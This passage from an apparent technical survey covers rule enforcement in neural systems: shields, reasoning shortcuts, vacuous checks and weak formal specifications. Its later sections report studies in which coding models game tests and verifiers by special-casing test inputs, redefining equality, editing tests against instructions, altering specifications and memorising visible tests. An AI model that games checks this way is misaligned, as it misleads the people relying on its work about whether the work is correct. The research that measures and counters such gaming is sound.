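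In a Seaquest test, the submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the model assumed. Fixed shields based on the original model failed. The adaptive shield kept enforcing the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen, and dropped goals of reaching divers only when they had become impossible.

Repair can start only after an assumption has visibly failed, which may be too late. On the icy road, the failure might first become visible when the car is at the stop line with a speed of 3, and no action can then stop it from crossing. The repair method guarantees that the system can satisfy its new rules from its current state, but here those rules would have to let the car cross.

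### Rules for a language model's tool calls

The same approach can restrict a language-model agent, whose actions are calls to tools such as a file system or an email program. For example, a rule might forbid the agent from sending email outside the company without the user's approval after it has read a confidential file. An automaton for this rule records whether the agent has read such a file and whether the user has approved the message. A program between the model and its tools updates the automaton after each call and refuses any call that would lead to the error state.

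Enforcing this rule doesn't require predicting the environment, because the program can always refuse to send an email. A rule about consequences, such as "never make the company's website unavailable", is harder to enforce. To guarantee it, a shield would need a model of how every permitted command could affect the website, including any delayed effects. Such a model is much harder to write for a company's software than for a water tank.

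## Reasoning shortcuts: constraints met with misread symbols

Shields and constraint layers act on symbols such as "pedestrian", not on the scene. A proof that every output satisfies a rule would therefore still hold even if the network set "pedestrian" to true only when the road was empty.

Designers often let the network learn these symbols indirectly because marking every pedestrian and traffic light in thousands of images is expensive, while the driver's action is easy to record. In a common design, a network reads the concepts from the image, fixed rules compute the action from them, and training compares only that action with the correct one. DeepProbLog works this way, and the semantic loss and logic tensor networks can also use this kind of data.

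A reasoning shortcut occurs when a system satisfies the rules and predicts correctly, but its concepts don't have their intended meanings. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) formally defines it as a case where the network fits the training labels as well as any network of its kind could, but its concept probabilities differ from the true ones.

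The table shows how a shortcut differs from other failures when a pedestrian is on the road and the light is green. It uses the two-way version of the rule, "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light".

| Case | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 1 | 0 | 1 | satisfied | right |
| Perception error | 0 | 0 | 0 | satisfied | wrong |
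| Broken rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | violated | wrong |
| Reasoning shortcut | 0 | 1 | 1 | satisfied | right |

A perception error raises the training loss, so more training or more examples can correct it. A constraint layer can prevent a broken rule. With a reasoning shortcut, the network misreads symbols but still meets the constraints, so neither the loss nor the rule check reveals the error. One such misreading could be an accident, but a network with a shortcut makes it systematically, and fitting the labels better would not remove it.

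### When the rules change

Suppose a self-driving car's network has a "red light" output that fires for both red lights and pedestrians, and a "pedestrian" output that never fires. The car still stops whenever it should, but its explanations are wrong, because it would give a red light as the reason for stopping in front of a pedestrian.

In a later review, Marconato and colleagues add an exception that allows the vehicle to go in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. When an ambulance that uses the same network approaches a person on the road, the network reports a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. The network's output satisfies every rule. If the exception required the vehicle to go instead of allowing it, a hard constraint would forbid the ambulance to stop.

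The review describes a similar case in reinforcement learning. An agent has to collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before reaching a door. It can swap the two symbols and still complete the task, but the swap can cause failures in a new task where the two objects have different roles.

### Counting the readings

The review also gives an example with handwritten digits. A network reads each digit separately, and the training set contains only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could get both sums right by reading every digit correctly, or by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

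Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 (0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on), and six add up to 5. Any pair from the first group can go with any from the second, so 60 readings fit the labels and 59 of them are shortcuts. The table shows how extra information changes this number.

| Training information | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The two sums, with a million more images of them | 60 |
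| The two sums, with a different reading for each digit | 36 |
| The two sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The two sums and the two products | 4 |
| Sums, products and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| The two sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

More images of the same sums don't help because all 60 readings fit them too. Two new combinations of digits leave only the correct reading. The sum 5 + 5 = 10 fixes the reading of 5 and therefore of 4, and 5 + 3 = 8 then fixes 3 and 2.

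### Why labels can leave the meaning open

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues turned this count into a general formula. Let g be the true concept values in a scene, α(g) the values the network reports, and β the rules that compute the label. A reading α fits the data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

The number of shortcuts is the number of readings that fit, minus one for the intended reading. This count includes only readings that always give the same answer for the same concept values. If two readings fit, a network that uses probabilities may also be able to mix them in any proportion.

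For the two-way driving rule, there are four combinations of pedestrian and red light. "Go" follows only from "neither", so the network must read that combination correctly. The other three all lead to "stop", and the network can output any of the three for each of them. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible readings, 26 of which are shortcuts, even if the training data contain every combination. The one-way rule, "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop", allows 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 readings, because the network can also output "neither" when the car stops.

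These shortcuts exist because the rules assign the same label to different situations. Swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" in "pedestrian or red light" does not change the formula's meaning, so the two symbols cannot be told apart from action labels.

A designer can change four things in the formula, including the rules, the set of combinations in the data, and the training objective. Rules that gave each of the four combinations a different number as its label would leave only the intended reading. The training objective can include a reconstruction term, which requires a second network to redraw the image from the concepts, so that two different digits cannot share a reading.

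The last is the set of readings the network can learn. If one network saw only the traffic light and another saw only the people, only one of the 27 readings would remain. But someone would first have to separate the people from the rest of the image, which requires detecting them.

The review presents a theorem that when only the intended reading fits the labels, any system that fits them perfectly has the right concepts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, correct rules, images that determine the concepts, and concepts that determine the label. It also requires applying the rules so that the system can't become certain of a label by hedging between concepts that lead to different labels. Probabilistic methods such as the semantic loss meet this condition, as do some forms of fuzzy logic.

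The review reports a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues for imperfect systems, on tasks in which one network reads every item separately. If the rules give a different label for each repeated value, such as 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, then the concept error approaches zero as the label error does. Sums meet this condition, but the question "do these two digits differ?" does not, because the answer is the same for 0 and 0 as for 1 and 1. This is why networks in the earlier experiment by van Krieken and colleagues could read 0 as 1 and 1 as 0 and still answer correctly.

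### How often networks take shortcuts

The formula shows only that shortcuts are possible. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether training leads to them, using DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and logic tensor networks. Their first tests used every possible combination of concepts. One task was to say whether three bits contained an odd number of ones, and the other was to add two handwritten digits. They trained networks until 30 for each method fitted the labels almost perfectly.

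All the networks in the bit task learned a shortcut, as did 83 to 100 percent of those in the addition task, depending on the method. When the networks had to read each item separately, none learned a shortcut in either task.

Reading the digits separately was not enough when the training data covered fewer combinations. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. The table gives F1 scores in percent. The entropy term rewards the network for using all ten digits about equally often.

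| | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums, no remedy | 85.1 | 99.3 | 98.1 |
| Digits, no remedy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Digits, reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Digits, entropy term | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Digits, two of the ten labelled | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Digits, all three remedies | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

Random guessing would have scored about 10 on the digits. Scores near zero mean the networks had learned consistent but wrong readings, which still gave the right sums.

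The third experiment used real dashcam images from the BDD-OIA dataset. The system had to choose among four actions based on 21 concepts, such as "road clear" and "obstacle". The researchers used DeepProbLog because it guarantees that the outputs satisfy the rules.

| F1 score (percent) | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
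| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The system that predicted concepts worst chose actions better than either system trained on concept labels. For some actions, it reported the same combination of concepts whatever was in the scene. A designer who compared only actions and rule violations would have picked one of the first two systems. Shortcuts explain only part of the concept error. Even training directly on concept labels reached only about 60 percent, partly because the images are difficult and some human labels for left turns were wrong.

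### Searching for shortcuts before training

Since the number of shortcuts depends on the rules and the data, a designer can look for them before training a network. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a solver looks for values that meet a list of conditions. Here, the solver looks for meanings of the network's outputs, other than the intended ones, that meet the conditions. If it finds none, there are no shortcuts.

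In one of their examples, four outputs stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 in an unknown order. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight orders satisfy both constraints. Fixing the meaning of one output leaves two orders, and also fixing one from the other pair leaves only the intended order.

A simpler check would be to swap each pair of symbols and see whether a rule breaks. Takemura and colleagues prove that, when every symbol has its own meaning, passing this check is necessary but not sufficient to rule out misread symbols. Suppose the only rules for a traffic light are that green follows red, amber follows green, and red follows amber. Swapping any two colours breaks a rule, but a network that calls red "green", green "amber" and amber "red" satisfies all three.

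Proving that no shortcut exists is as hard, in the worst case, as proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Counting shortcuts is #P-complete, like the counting problem behind the semantic loss. The solver still took less than a second on each of eight tasks, but it stopped after finding 10,000 shortcuts. Another program then removed shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one output at a time. The table shows four of the eight tasks.

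| Task | Shortcuts | Shortcuts if no two outputs share a meaning | Outputs the program had to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two binary digits differ? | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 | 2 of 10 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 of 8 |
| Driving (BDD-OIA) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 of 21 |

The rules determined most of the meanings in the arithmetic tasks, but in the driving task the program had to fix every meaning, so the rules saved no labelling. This probably overstates the problem, since the researchers used two to eight invented examples for each non-arithmetic task, and a full training set could rule out many of these shortcuts. The program also does not look for the smallest set of outputs to fix, so it may fix more than necessary.

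### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In the worst case, every combination of concepts needs a label, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations and misread the others. Twenty-one true-or-false concepts have about 2.1 million combinations. Large vision-language models can supply labels at little cost, but the review notes that they sometimes misidentify even basic visual concepts.

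Training on several tasks at once can prevent reasoning shortcuts without concept labels. In another of the 2023 experiments, networks saw three pairs of digits and had to predict their sum, their product or both. DeepProbLog's F1 score for the digits was 0 with sums alone, 37.6 percent with products alone and 99.8 percent with both. However, every example then needs two labels, and the designer has to find a second task that separates the concepts a network confuses when trained only on the first. The emergency rule could serve as such a task for driving, but only if the training data included emergencies with and without pedestrians.

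**Prototypes** let a few concept labels influence how the network reads unlabelled images. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025), the network maps each image to a point in a high-dimensional space. A concept's prototype is the average position of its labelled examples, and the probability that a new image shows the concept falls as the image's squared distance from the prototype grows. Similar images therefore tend to get the same reading, even when the rules would allow different ones.

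With one labelled image per digit, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for the digits in MNIST-EvenOdd from 4 to 96 percent. Pretraining an ordinary network on the same images, plus more than 150 altered copies, gave 55 percent. For patterns of coloured shapes, prototypes reached 94 percent, but ordinary pretraining reached 91, so most of the gain came from the labels. The method needs a labelled example of nearly every concept. The score for shapes fell to 65 percent with one concept unlabelled and to 42 percent with two.

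Real driving scenes were much harder. With 126 fully labelled images, Andolfi and Giunchiglia raised the concept score from 8 to 16 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. Their theory assumes that images of the same concept form a separate cluster. That is plausible for digits, but a street scene contains many concepts at once, and a pedestrian may occupy only a small part of it. (Their baseline score differs greatly from the 39.4 percent in the 2023 experiment, so the results of the two papers are not comparable.)

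Ensembles can reveal shortcuts, though they don't remove them. The review describes bears, a method from 2024 that trains several networks to predict the labels correctly while encouraging them to interpret the concepts differently. One network might classify pedestrians as red lights, while another classifies red lights as pedestrians. Their averaged prediction is uncertain about both concepts but stays confident about green lights, which all the networks must classify correctly.

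Using several networks requires no concept labels, and five to ten are enough in practice, though training them multiplies the computation. People can then label only the concepts on which the networks disagree. A cautious controller could also treat an uncertain "pedestrian" as a pedestrian. But the networks can agree and still be wrong, because they may all have learned the same shortcut.

### What a proof about symbols says about the road

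An enforced rule can protect people on the road only if the "pedestrian" symbol is true whenever a pedestrian is there, and a proof about a constraint layer cannot establish that.

This is a form of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get a meaning that does not depend on people interpreting them. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who described the problem in 1990, distinguished discrimination (giving different things different symbols) from identification (giving each thing the right symbol). A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 discriminates perfectly between them but identifies none of them correctly.

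Tests on labelled images can partly establish whether the network reads its symbols correctly. If it detects 99.9 percent of pedestrians in a representative test, the enforced rule makes the system choose "stop" for at least 99.9 percent of pedestrians in similar conditions. This rate is measured, not proven, and may not hold when the data change. Correct actions can also be evidence that the network reads its symbols correctly, even without concept labels, but only if the designer has shown that no other reading fits the rules and data.

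Marconato and colleagues note in their review that a shortcut does no harm if only the car's actions matter and neither the rules nor the data will change. But they also warn that shortcuts can cause problems in formal verification, in which a program tries to prove that a network has some property. To state the property "the car always stops for pedestrians", engineers may have to use a trained network to define "pedestrian". If that network detects red lights instead, the program may correctly prove that the car always stops for red lights, and the engineers will think it has proved that the car always stops for pedestrians.

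## Meeting a constraint while defeating its purpose

Misreading symbols is only one way a system can satisfy a rule and still defeat its purpose. A system satisfies a rule when it produces only outputs the rule allows, but the rule's purpose is the result people wanted when they wrote it, such as fewer pedestrians hit by cars. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) calls the difference between a written requirement and people's intent a requirement gap. Proving that a system meets the requirement cannot close this gap, because the proof starts from the written requirement.

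| Failure | Example with the driving rule |
|---|---|
| Trivial satisfaction | The network learns to report fewer pedestrians, so the rule rarely requires a stop. |
| Inaction | The car never moves. |
| Harm outside the rule | The car stops for a pedestrian while it is on a railway crossing. |
| Exploiting a weak specification | The software counts any speed below 2 km/h as a stop, and a car rewarded for progress learns to creep towards pedestrians. |

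### Trivial satisfaction

If the network assigns probabilities of 0.3 to a pedestrian, 0.2 to a red light and 0.4 to "stop", the driving rule holds with probability 0.736. If training lowers the pedestrian probability to 0, only a red light without a stop can violate the rule, which has probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The probability of satisfying the rule rises to 0.88 and the semantic loss falls from 0.31 to 0.13, but the car is no more likely to brake. To get the same improvement by changing only the probability of "stop", the network would have to raise it from 0.4 to about 0.73.

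*Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* defines fuzzy implication so that its truth value never falls when the condition becomes less true. Fuzzy logic therefore has the same weakness whichever operators the designer chooses.

Labels normally counteract this, because missing a labelled pedestrian increases the ordinary loss. The danger is greatest for concepts without labels. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this case on handwritten digits. They removed the labels from all the sixes and instead supplied the rule that an image is a six if it looks like a nine when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule without learning to recognise a six, by never classifying a turned image as a nine.

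Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, ran the test on several systems.

| System (percent of sixes) | Not read as a nine when turned | Recognised as a six |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Logic tensor network | 99.6 | 7.8 |
| DeepProbLog | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 96.9 | 0.0 |
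| DeepStochLog | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Method of Takemura and Inoue | 77.7 | 92.3 |

The semantic loss made the rule's condition false for every six and taught the network nothing about sixes. It also lowered accuracy over all ten digits from 88.4 to 76.1 percent.

Li and colleagues' remedy gives each way of satisfying the rule its own weight, learned during training. They reported 98.8 percent accuracy, close to that of a network trained on fully labelled data, so the zero in the later test suggests that their remedy depends heavily on the training set-up. Takemura and Inoue's method pushes each output towards a definite true or false. It did well here but recognised only 42.4 percent of sixes in a second digit dataset.

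A simpler remedy is to treat the pedestrian and red-light values as fixed when computing the rule's part of the loss. Training can then satisfy the driving rule only by raising the value of "stop". But a network that always outputs "stop" satisfies the rule perfectly, so the remedy only replaces one trivial solution with another unless labels also teach the car when to drive.

Engineers can also test for trivial satisfaction after training. Hardware designers have long used this kind of test, called vacuity detection. For the driving rule, engineers would replace "stop" with "false" and check the rule again. If it still holds on every test scene, the network never reported a pedestrian or a red light. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites experience at IBM, where about 20 percent of formulas were trivially true in the first verification runs, and trivial truth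 always pointed to a real mistake.

### Inaction

An agent that stands still may never trigger its shield. *Safety through Permissibility* (2024) notes that shields do not guarantee that an agent learns its task.

Training can unintentionally teach a model to do nothing. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs and prove them correct. Most early attempts scored near zero, so a model lost nothing by submitting no program. Without a penalty for this, the share of attempts with no submission rose over the first twenty training steps. The researchers therefore scored non-submissions at −1.5, lower than any genuine attempt could get. On three other sets of problems, the models submitted nothing in 2 to 13 percent of cases before training and always submitted something afterwards.

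A check that applies to every item of some kind passes when there are no such items, just as "every pedestrian is safe" is true of an empty street. For example, a report without citations passes the check "every citation refers to a real case". *Bounded Loops* (2026) identifies 47 checks with this flaw in a published catalogue for AI agents. Reviewers tend to miss the flaw because each check is correct but incomplete.

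The usual remedy is to add a liveness property, such as "the car eventually arrives". A shield cannot enforce this on its own, but it can keep the goal reachable. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) does so by blocking dead ends as well as dangerous states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) proposes loosening the shield when the agent stops making progress and tightening it afterwards, which accepts more risk. Liveness also does not prevent trivial satisfaction, since a car that fails to report pedestrians will arrive sooner.

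### Harm outside the rule

Suppose a hospital's software requires a JSON object whose "diagnosis" field contains one of 50 listed conditions. Constrained decoding can guarantee this format, but "migraine" and "stroke" both satisfy it, whatever the patient has. If the list has no entry for "unknown", the constraint forces the model to name a condition even when the evidence supports none. Similarly, a well-typed program can fail its tests because types do not specify the program's purpose.

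A designer can add rules, for example that certain symptoms exclude certain diagnoses, but each rule covers only a harm that somebody has thought of. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026) describes AI agents that repeatedly rewrite software to make it faster, and reports that apparent gains often came from breaking requirements nobody had written down. It uses a second model to regularly compare the code with the specification and turn any such violations it finds into explicit checks. These checks stop the agents from repeating a violation once the second model has detected it.

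### Proofs of weak specifications

A program verifier such as Dafny proves that a program meets a formal specification on every permitted input. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* argues for proofs because tests cover only finitely many inputs. But a proof is only as informative as the specification, particularly its postcondition, which states what must be true of the result.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the postcondition requires only a non-negative result, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes verification.

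Researchers rebuilt an earlier system with Claude Opus 4.7 and used it to write 1,640 programs for HumanEval. The verifier accepted 99.1 percent of them. Of those, 94.7 percent had no postcondition, and only 1.9 percent had one that referred to a separately defined specification. The example in the system's prompt had no postcondition either, so the model was not cheating. The mistake was to treat the verifier's acceptance as evidence that the programs were correct. In the researchers' own system, every program has a postcondition tied to a specification, yet on two collections of Rust tasks, 11.5 and 14.8 percent of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

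Weak specifications are also common when models write them. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 specifications for Java programs that a verifier had accepted, nearly all of them written by language models. Only 35.6 percent both held on most correct runs and rejected most wrong outputs. One specification, for a program that swaps the case of letters, required only that a lower-case letter become some upper-case letter. A program that turned every "a" into "Q" would have met it.

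*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The ranges in the table cover three verification systems.

| Percent of tasks | 500 smaller tasks | 242 larger tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Code change passes hidden tests | 85.0 | 61.2 |
| It also survives a search for counterexamples | 58.2 | 17.4 |
| Passes hidden tests when the model writes its own specification | 83.8 to 85.6 | 49.2 to 50.8 |
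| Passes hidden tests with a correct specification supplied | 94.0 to 96.2 | 55.8 to 59.9 |
| The model's own specification passes an audit | 46.0 to 61.4 | 31.0 to 49.2 |

An input counted as a counterexample only if the model's change failed on it and the project's real fix worked. On the smaller tasks, the model's specifications usually failed the audit because they covered only some of the functions involved in the fix. A correct specification helped a great deal on these tasks. It did not help on the larger tasks, perhaps because it led the model to focus on only part of the change.

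More capable models do not automatically write better specifications. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), GPT-5.5 wrote many more well-formed specifications than two other models but only slightly more correct ones.

### Programs written to pass the tests

A test suite is also a specification, and usually a weak one. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models exploit tests by changing the tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. One version changes a single expected value, for example requiring that 7 not be prime, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. No program that follows the instructions can pass, so every pass means the model violated them. The prompt tells models to stop and report faulty tests, and not to edit the tests or tailor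 their code to them.

GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the tasks from real software projects that had an altered value and 54 percent of those that had contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9 percent of short, self-contained problems with an altered value. Some programs checked for the exact test input and returned the required answer, a practice known as special-casing. Others counted how many times the test called them and changed their answer on the second call, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded.

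These rates should be read with some caution, partly because they come from 2025 models. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) also reports that the benchmark's own changes had broken 54 of the 348 software-project tasks in one version and 66 in the other. *EvilGenie* (2025) objects that in many of the recorded violations the model corrected a wrong test, which is arguably what a user would want. This objection applies to edits to the tests but not to special-casing, which OpenAI's models usually used on tasks with an altered value.

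*SpecBench* (2026) avoids the objection by using tasks that can be solved honestly. Agents see tests for each feature of a large program, while hidden tests combine the features. The difference between the two pass rates measures how closely an agent has fitted its program to the visible tests. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Building to the Test* that every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, and that the difference grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs instead of a compiler.

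### Filters and training

A fixed filter does not change the network, but most of the outputs it accepts may still exploit a gap in its check. Suppose that on a hard task a network produces a genuine solution 1 percent of the time and an output that exploits the gap 5 percent of the time. The filter accepts both, so five out of six accepted outputs exploit the gap. The network still produces such outputs only 5 percent of the time, but if training rewards every accepted output, that rate can rise, because exploiting the gap is the network's most common way of earning a reward.

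*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows this problem in models trained to explain their decisions, in a setting where faithfulness could be measured exactly. With one overly lenient check, the measured reward became nearly perfect while the true reward diverged from it. The two did not diverge when a model was trained on the exact measure.

A model can also defeat a rule's purpose without having been trained against the rule. When Zhong and colleagues let models see which tests had failed and try again, the average violation rate on contradictory tests rose from 33 to 38 percent with no training. The behavior can also come from earlier training. In Ma and colleagues' experiment on programs with proofs, models altered the specification in 10 to 45 percent of submissions before any training against the verifier, despite instructions not to.

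An agent that learns from reward while a shield is on is also under pressure to exploit the shield's rule. The rule stays fixed, but the agent learns to take whichever allowed actions earn the most reward, such as creeping forward at just under 2 km/h. A fixed filter is therefore safer only when the network's behaviour is not selected based on what the filter allows.

Training can also remove some forms of cheating if the check covers them. Ma and colleagues gave a complete, honest proof a score of 2 to 3 and a partial one 0 to 1. They gave a program that passed the verifier with an altered specification a score below 0, and one that assumed what it should have proved −2 or less. In their largest model, both forms of cheating fell to near zero. But the check for assumptions relies on a list of forbidden constructs, and in one recorded attempt the model generated text about whether a differently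 worded assumption would get past it.

*A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes verifier integrity, which is whether the check is safe from tampering, from specification adequacy, which is whether the check captures the task. Preventing changes to a weak specification does not make it stronger. Access limits have the same shortcoming. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them but not from special-casing them. Hiding the tests brought violations close to zero but worsened performance on ordinary tasks. Letting a model flag a task for human attention cut GPT-5's violation rate on contradictory tests from 54 to 9 percent but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

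### Audits and layers of rules

One way to audit a specification for weaknesses is to give the checker answers that are known to be wrong. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in 36 of the 106 tasks in a programming benchmark, the correct solution still received full marks after one piece was removed. Another way is to compare a program, its tests and its specification, which should all reflect the same intent, as Ji and Xu do in *Finding Specification Blind Spots via Fuzz Testing*. If the code and tests require a behaviour that the specification does not, the specification is probably incomplete.

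Models can do some of this work. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, report that on HumanEval's small, clearly stated tasks, the AI audits that finished found every defect and accepted every sound package. Real projects are harder. *SpecGuard* (2026) translates a bug report into formal logic to check whether a test follows from it. Even when the report covered the behaviour in question, the system certified the test in only 55 percent of runs. Of 99 wrong verdicts the researchers examined, 69 percent arose in matching the formal version of the report with that of the test, and none came from the proof checker. An auditor also works from its own understanding of the purpose, so it can miss the same things the author missed.

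Several independent checks can catch errors that one alone would miss. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI-written encryption software that always encoded two bits per number, which is correct only for the smallest security setting. The software passed every proof because the specification did not capture this part of the standard. Tests with known answers for the larger settings exposed the mistake.

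Layering checks helps less when they miss the same things. If one check misses 10 percent of harmful outputs and another misses 15 percent, together they miss 1.5 percent when their mistakes are independent, but 10 percent when the second misses everything that the first does. Checks written by the same people from the same description are likely to miss the same harms. Each added rule also removes some allowed actions. Enough rules can prevent a car from moving at all, so a designer who adds safety rules also has to check that the car can still reach its destination.

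## Constraint satisfaction when the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use, such as when a driving system trained on summer videos is used in snow. Engineers then need to know whether the outputs still satisfy the constraints and whether they are still correct, but many studies report one number for both.

A hard constraint guarantees that the outputs satisfy the rule. The maximum rule's guarantee, for example, does not depend on the training data, so it still holds when conditions change from sunshine to snow. Some guarantees are narrower, such as DeepSaDe's, which covers only inputs within chosen bounds.

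A hard constraint does not guarantee that the outputs are right. In the earlier example, a network learns only from the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 and gets both right while misreading all four digits. If it is later given all 16 ordered pairs of these digits, the reported sum always equals the sum of the reported digits, but it is the true sum for only four pairs. For 4 + 3, the system reports 3 + 1 = 4.

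A shift in the data can also make the rule itself false. In many countries a traffic light shows one colour at a time, but in Britain red and amber light up together before green. A system built to output exactly one colour could never report this correctly, however well it detected the lights.

### SATNet, AKOrN and NeurASP

*Position* bases much of its argument on Sudoku puzzles with fewer given digits than the training puzzles. On these harder puzzles, the share of boards solved by SATNet, a network layer that learns logical rules from solved examples, fell from 98.3 to 3.2 percent. AKOrN, a network whose units influence one another like coupled oscillators, solved 89.5 percent of them. NeurASP, which passes the digits it reads to a logic solver, satisfied every rule.

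The SATNet and AKOrN figures come from a table in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (Miyato, Löwe and colleagues, 2024). *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (Du, Mao and Tenenbaum, 2024) had already reported the SATNet result. The networks trained on boards with 31 to 42 given digits. The harder boards came from a separate collection and had 17 to 34 given digits.

| Boards completely right (percent) | Boards like those in training | Fewer given digits |
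|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 98.3 | 3.2 |
| Transformer | 98.6 | 5.2 |
| Recurrent relational network | 99.8 | 28.6 |
| Method of Du and colleagues | 99.4 | 62.1 |
| AKOrN | 100.0 | 89.5 |

Scores on familiar boards barely predicted these differences. The five systems' scores are within two percentage points of one another on familiar boards but span 86 points on the harder ones. AKOrN needed a lot of computation to do well on the harder boards. Running it for more steps raised its score from 17 to 52 percent. To raise it to 89.5 percent, the researchers had AKOrN attempt each puzzle 4,096 times and kept the attempt with the lowest "energy", a number computed from the network's internal state.

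We cannot use these figures to answer the two questions separately, because a proper Sudoku has only one solution. A completed board that keeps the given digits is therefore correct exactly when it satisfies the rules. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about mazes with a single solution path. It treats having one solution as an advantage because no valid alternative can be marked wrong, but this is a drawback for studying distribution shift.

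A simple program could have caught all of SATNet's wrong answers by checking each board against the rules and the given digits, without needing the solutions.

### A comparison of different tasks

*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) took pictures of Sudoku boards as input. Its network only had to read the digits, because a solver filled in the empty cells using rules the researchers had written by hand. SATNet and AKOrN received the digits as symbols and had to learn the rules from solved boards.

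Yang and colleagues did not test their system on boards with fewer given digits than in training, so its perfect score under that shift is inferred from its design. The inference is safe because a correct solver may take longer on a harder puzzle but will not break a rule. A change in the pictures, such as a new typeface, would be a more serious test, and their results with very little training data suggest what could happen.

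| Training boards | Network alone reads the whole board correctly (percent) | With the solver, board read and solved correctly (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 71 |
| 19 | 72 | 95 |
| 25 | 100 | 100 |

With 15 training boards, enforcing the rules corrected many misreadings, because the solver rejects any set of given digits that has no solution. Checking the given digits for conflicts raised the share of boards read correctly from 15 to 49 percent, and requiring a solution raised it to 71 percent. On the other 29 percent of boards, the system still misread at least one cell. Any board it returned in those cases satisfied every rule of Sudoku but solved a different puzzle, so checking it against the rules would not have revealed the error.

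*Position* defends the comparison by arguing that the tasks are meant to differ, because writing down the rules turns a reasoning problem into a perception problem. This is good engineering advice when the rules are known, but weaker evidence about what networks can learn.

The paper combines results from two differently trained networks when it says that the recurrent relational network used 216,000 training examples and its accuracy still fell sharply under the same shift. *Recurrent Relational Networks* (Palm, Paquet and Winther, 2017) reports that the network trained on 216,000 examples solved 96.6 percent of puzzles with only 17 given digits. The network that scored 28.6 percent had trained only on the easier boards, so much of the drop seems to come from the narrow range of the training data.

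The Sudoku results also provide little evidence about soft constraints such as the semantic loss, because SATNet and AKOrN were trained without the rules, whereas the semantic loss puts a known formula into training. Whether using the semantic loss would have reduced the collapse is an open question.

### The 1 percent test

*Position* states that a network would refute its thesis by violating the constraints in less than 1 percent of cases on a shifted benchmark registered in advance. The network would have to do this without a solver or rule checker at run time and without a design that enforces the constraints.

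The paper cites GPT-5's score of 33 percent on a set of puzzles from Sudoku-Bench as evidence that larger models will not pass. *Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark of Sudoku variants with unusual extra rules and found that the leading language models of the time solved fewer than 15 percent unaided. Both scores are for models from 2025, so they do not show what current models can do. They also measure how many puzzles a model solves, not how often it breaks a rule.

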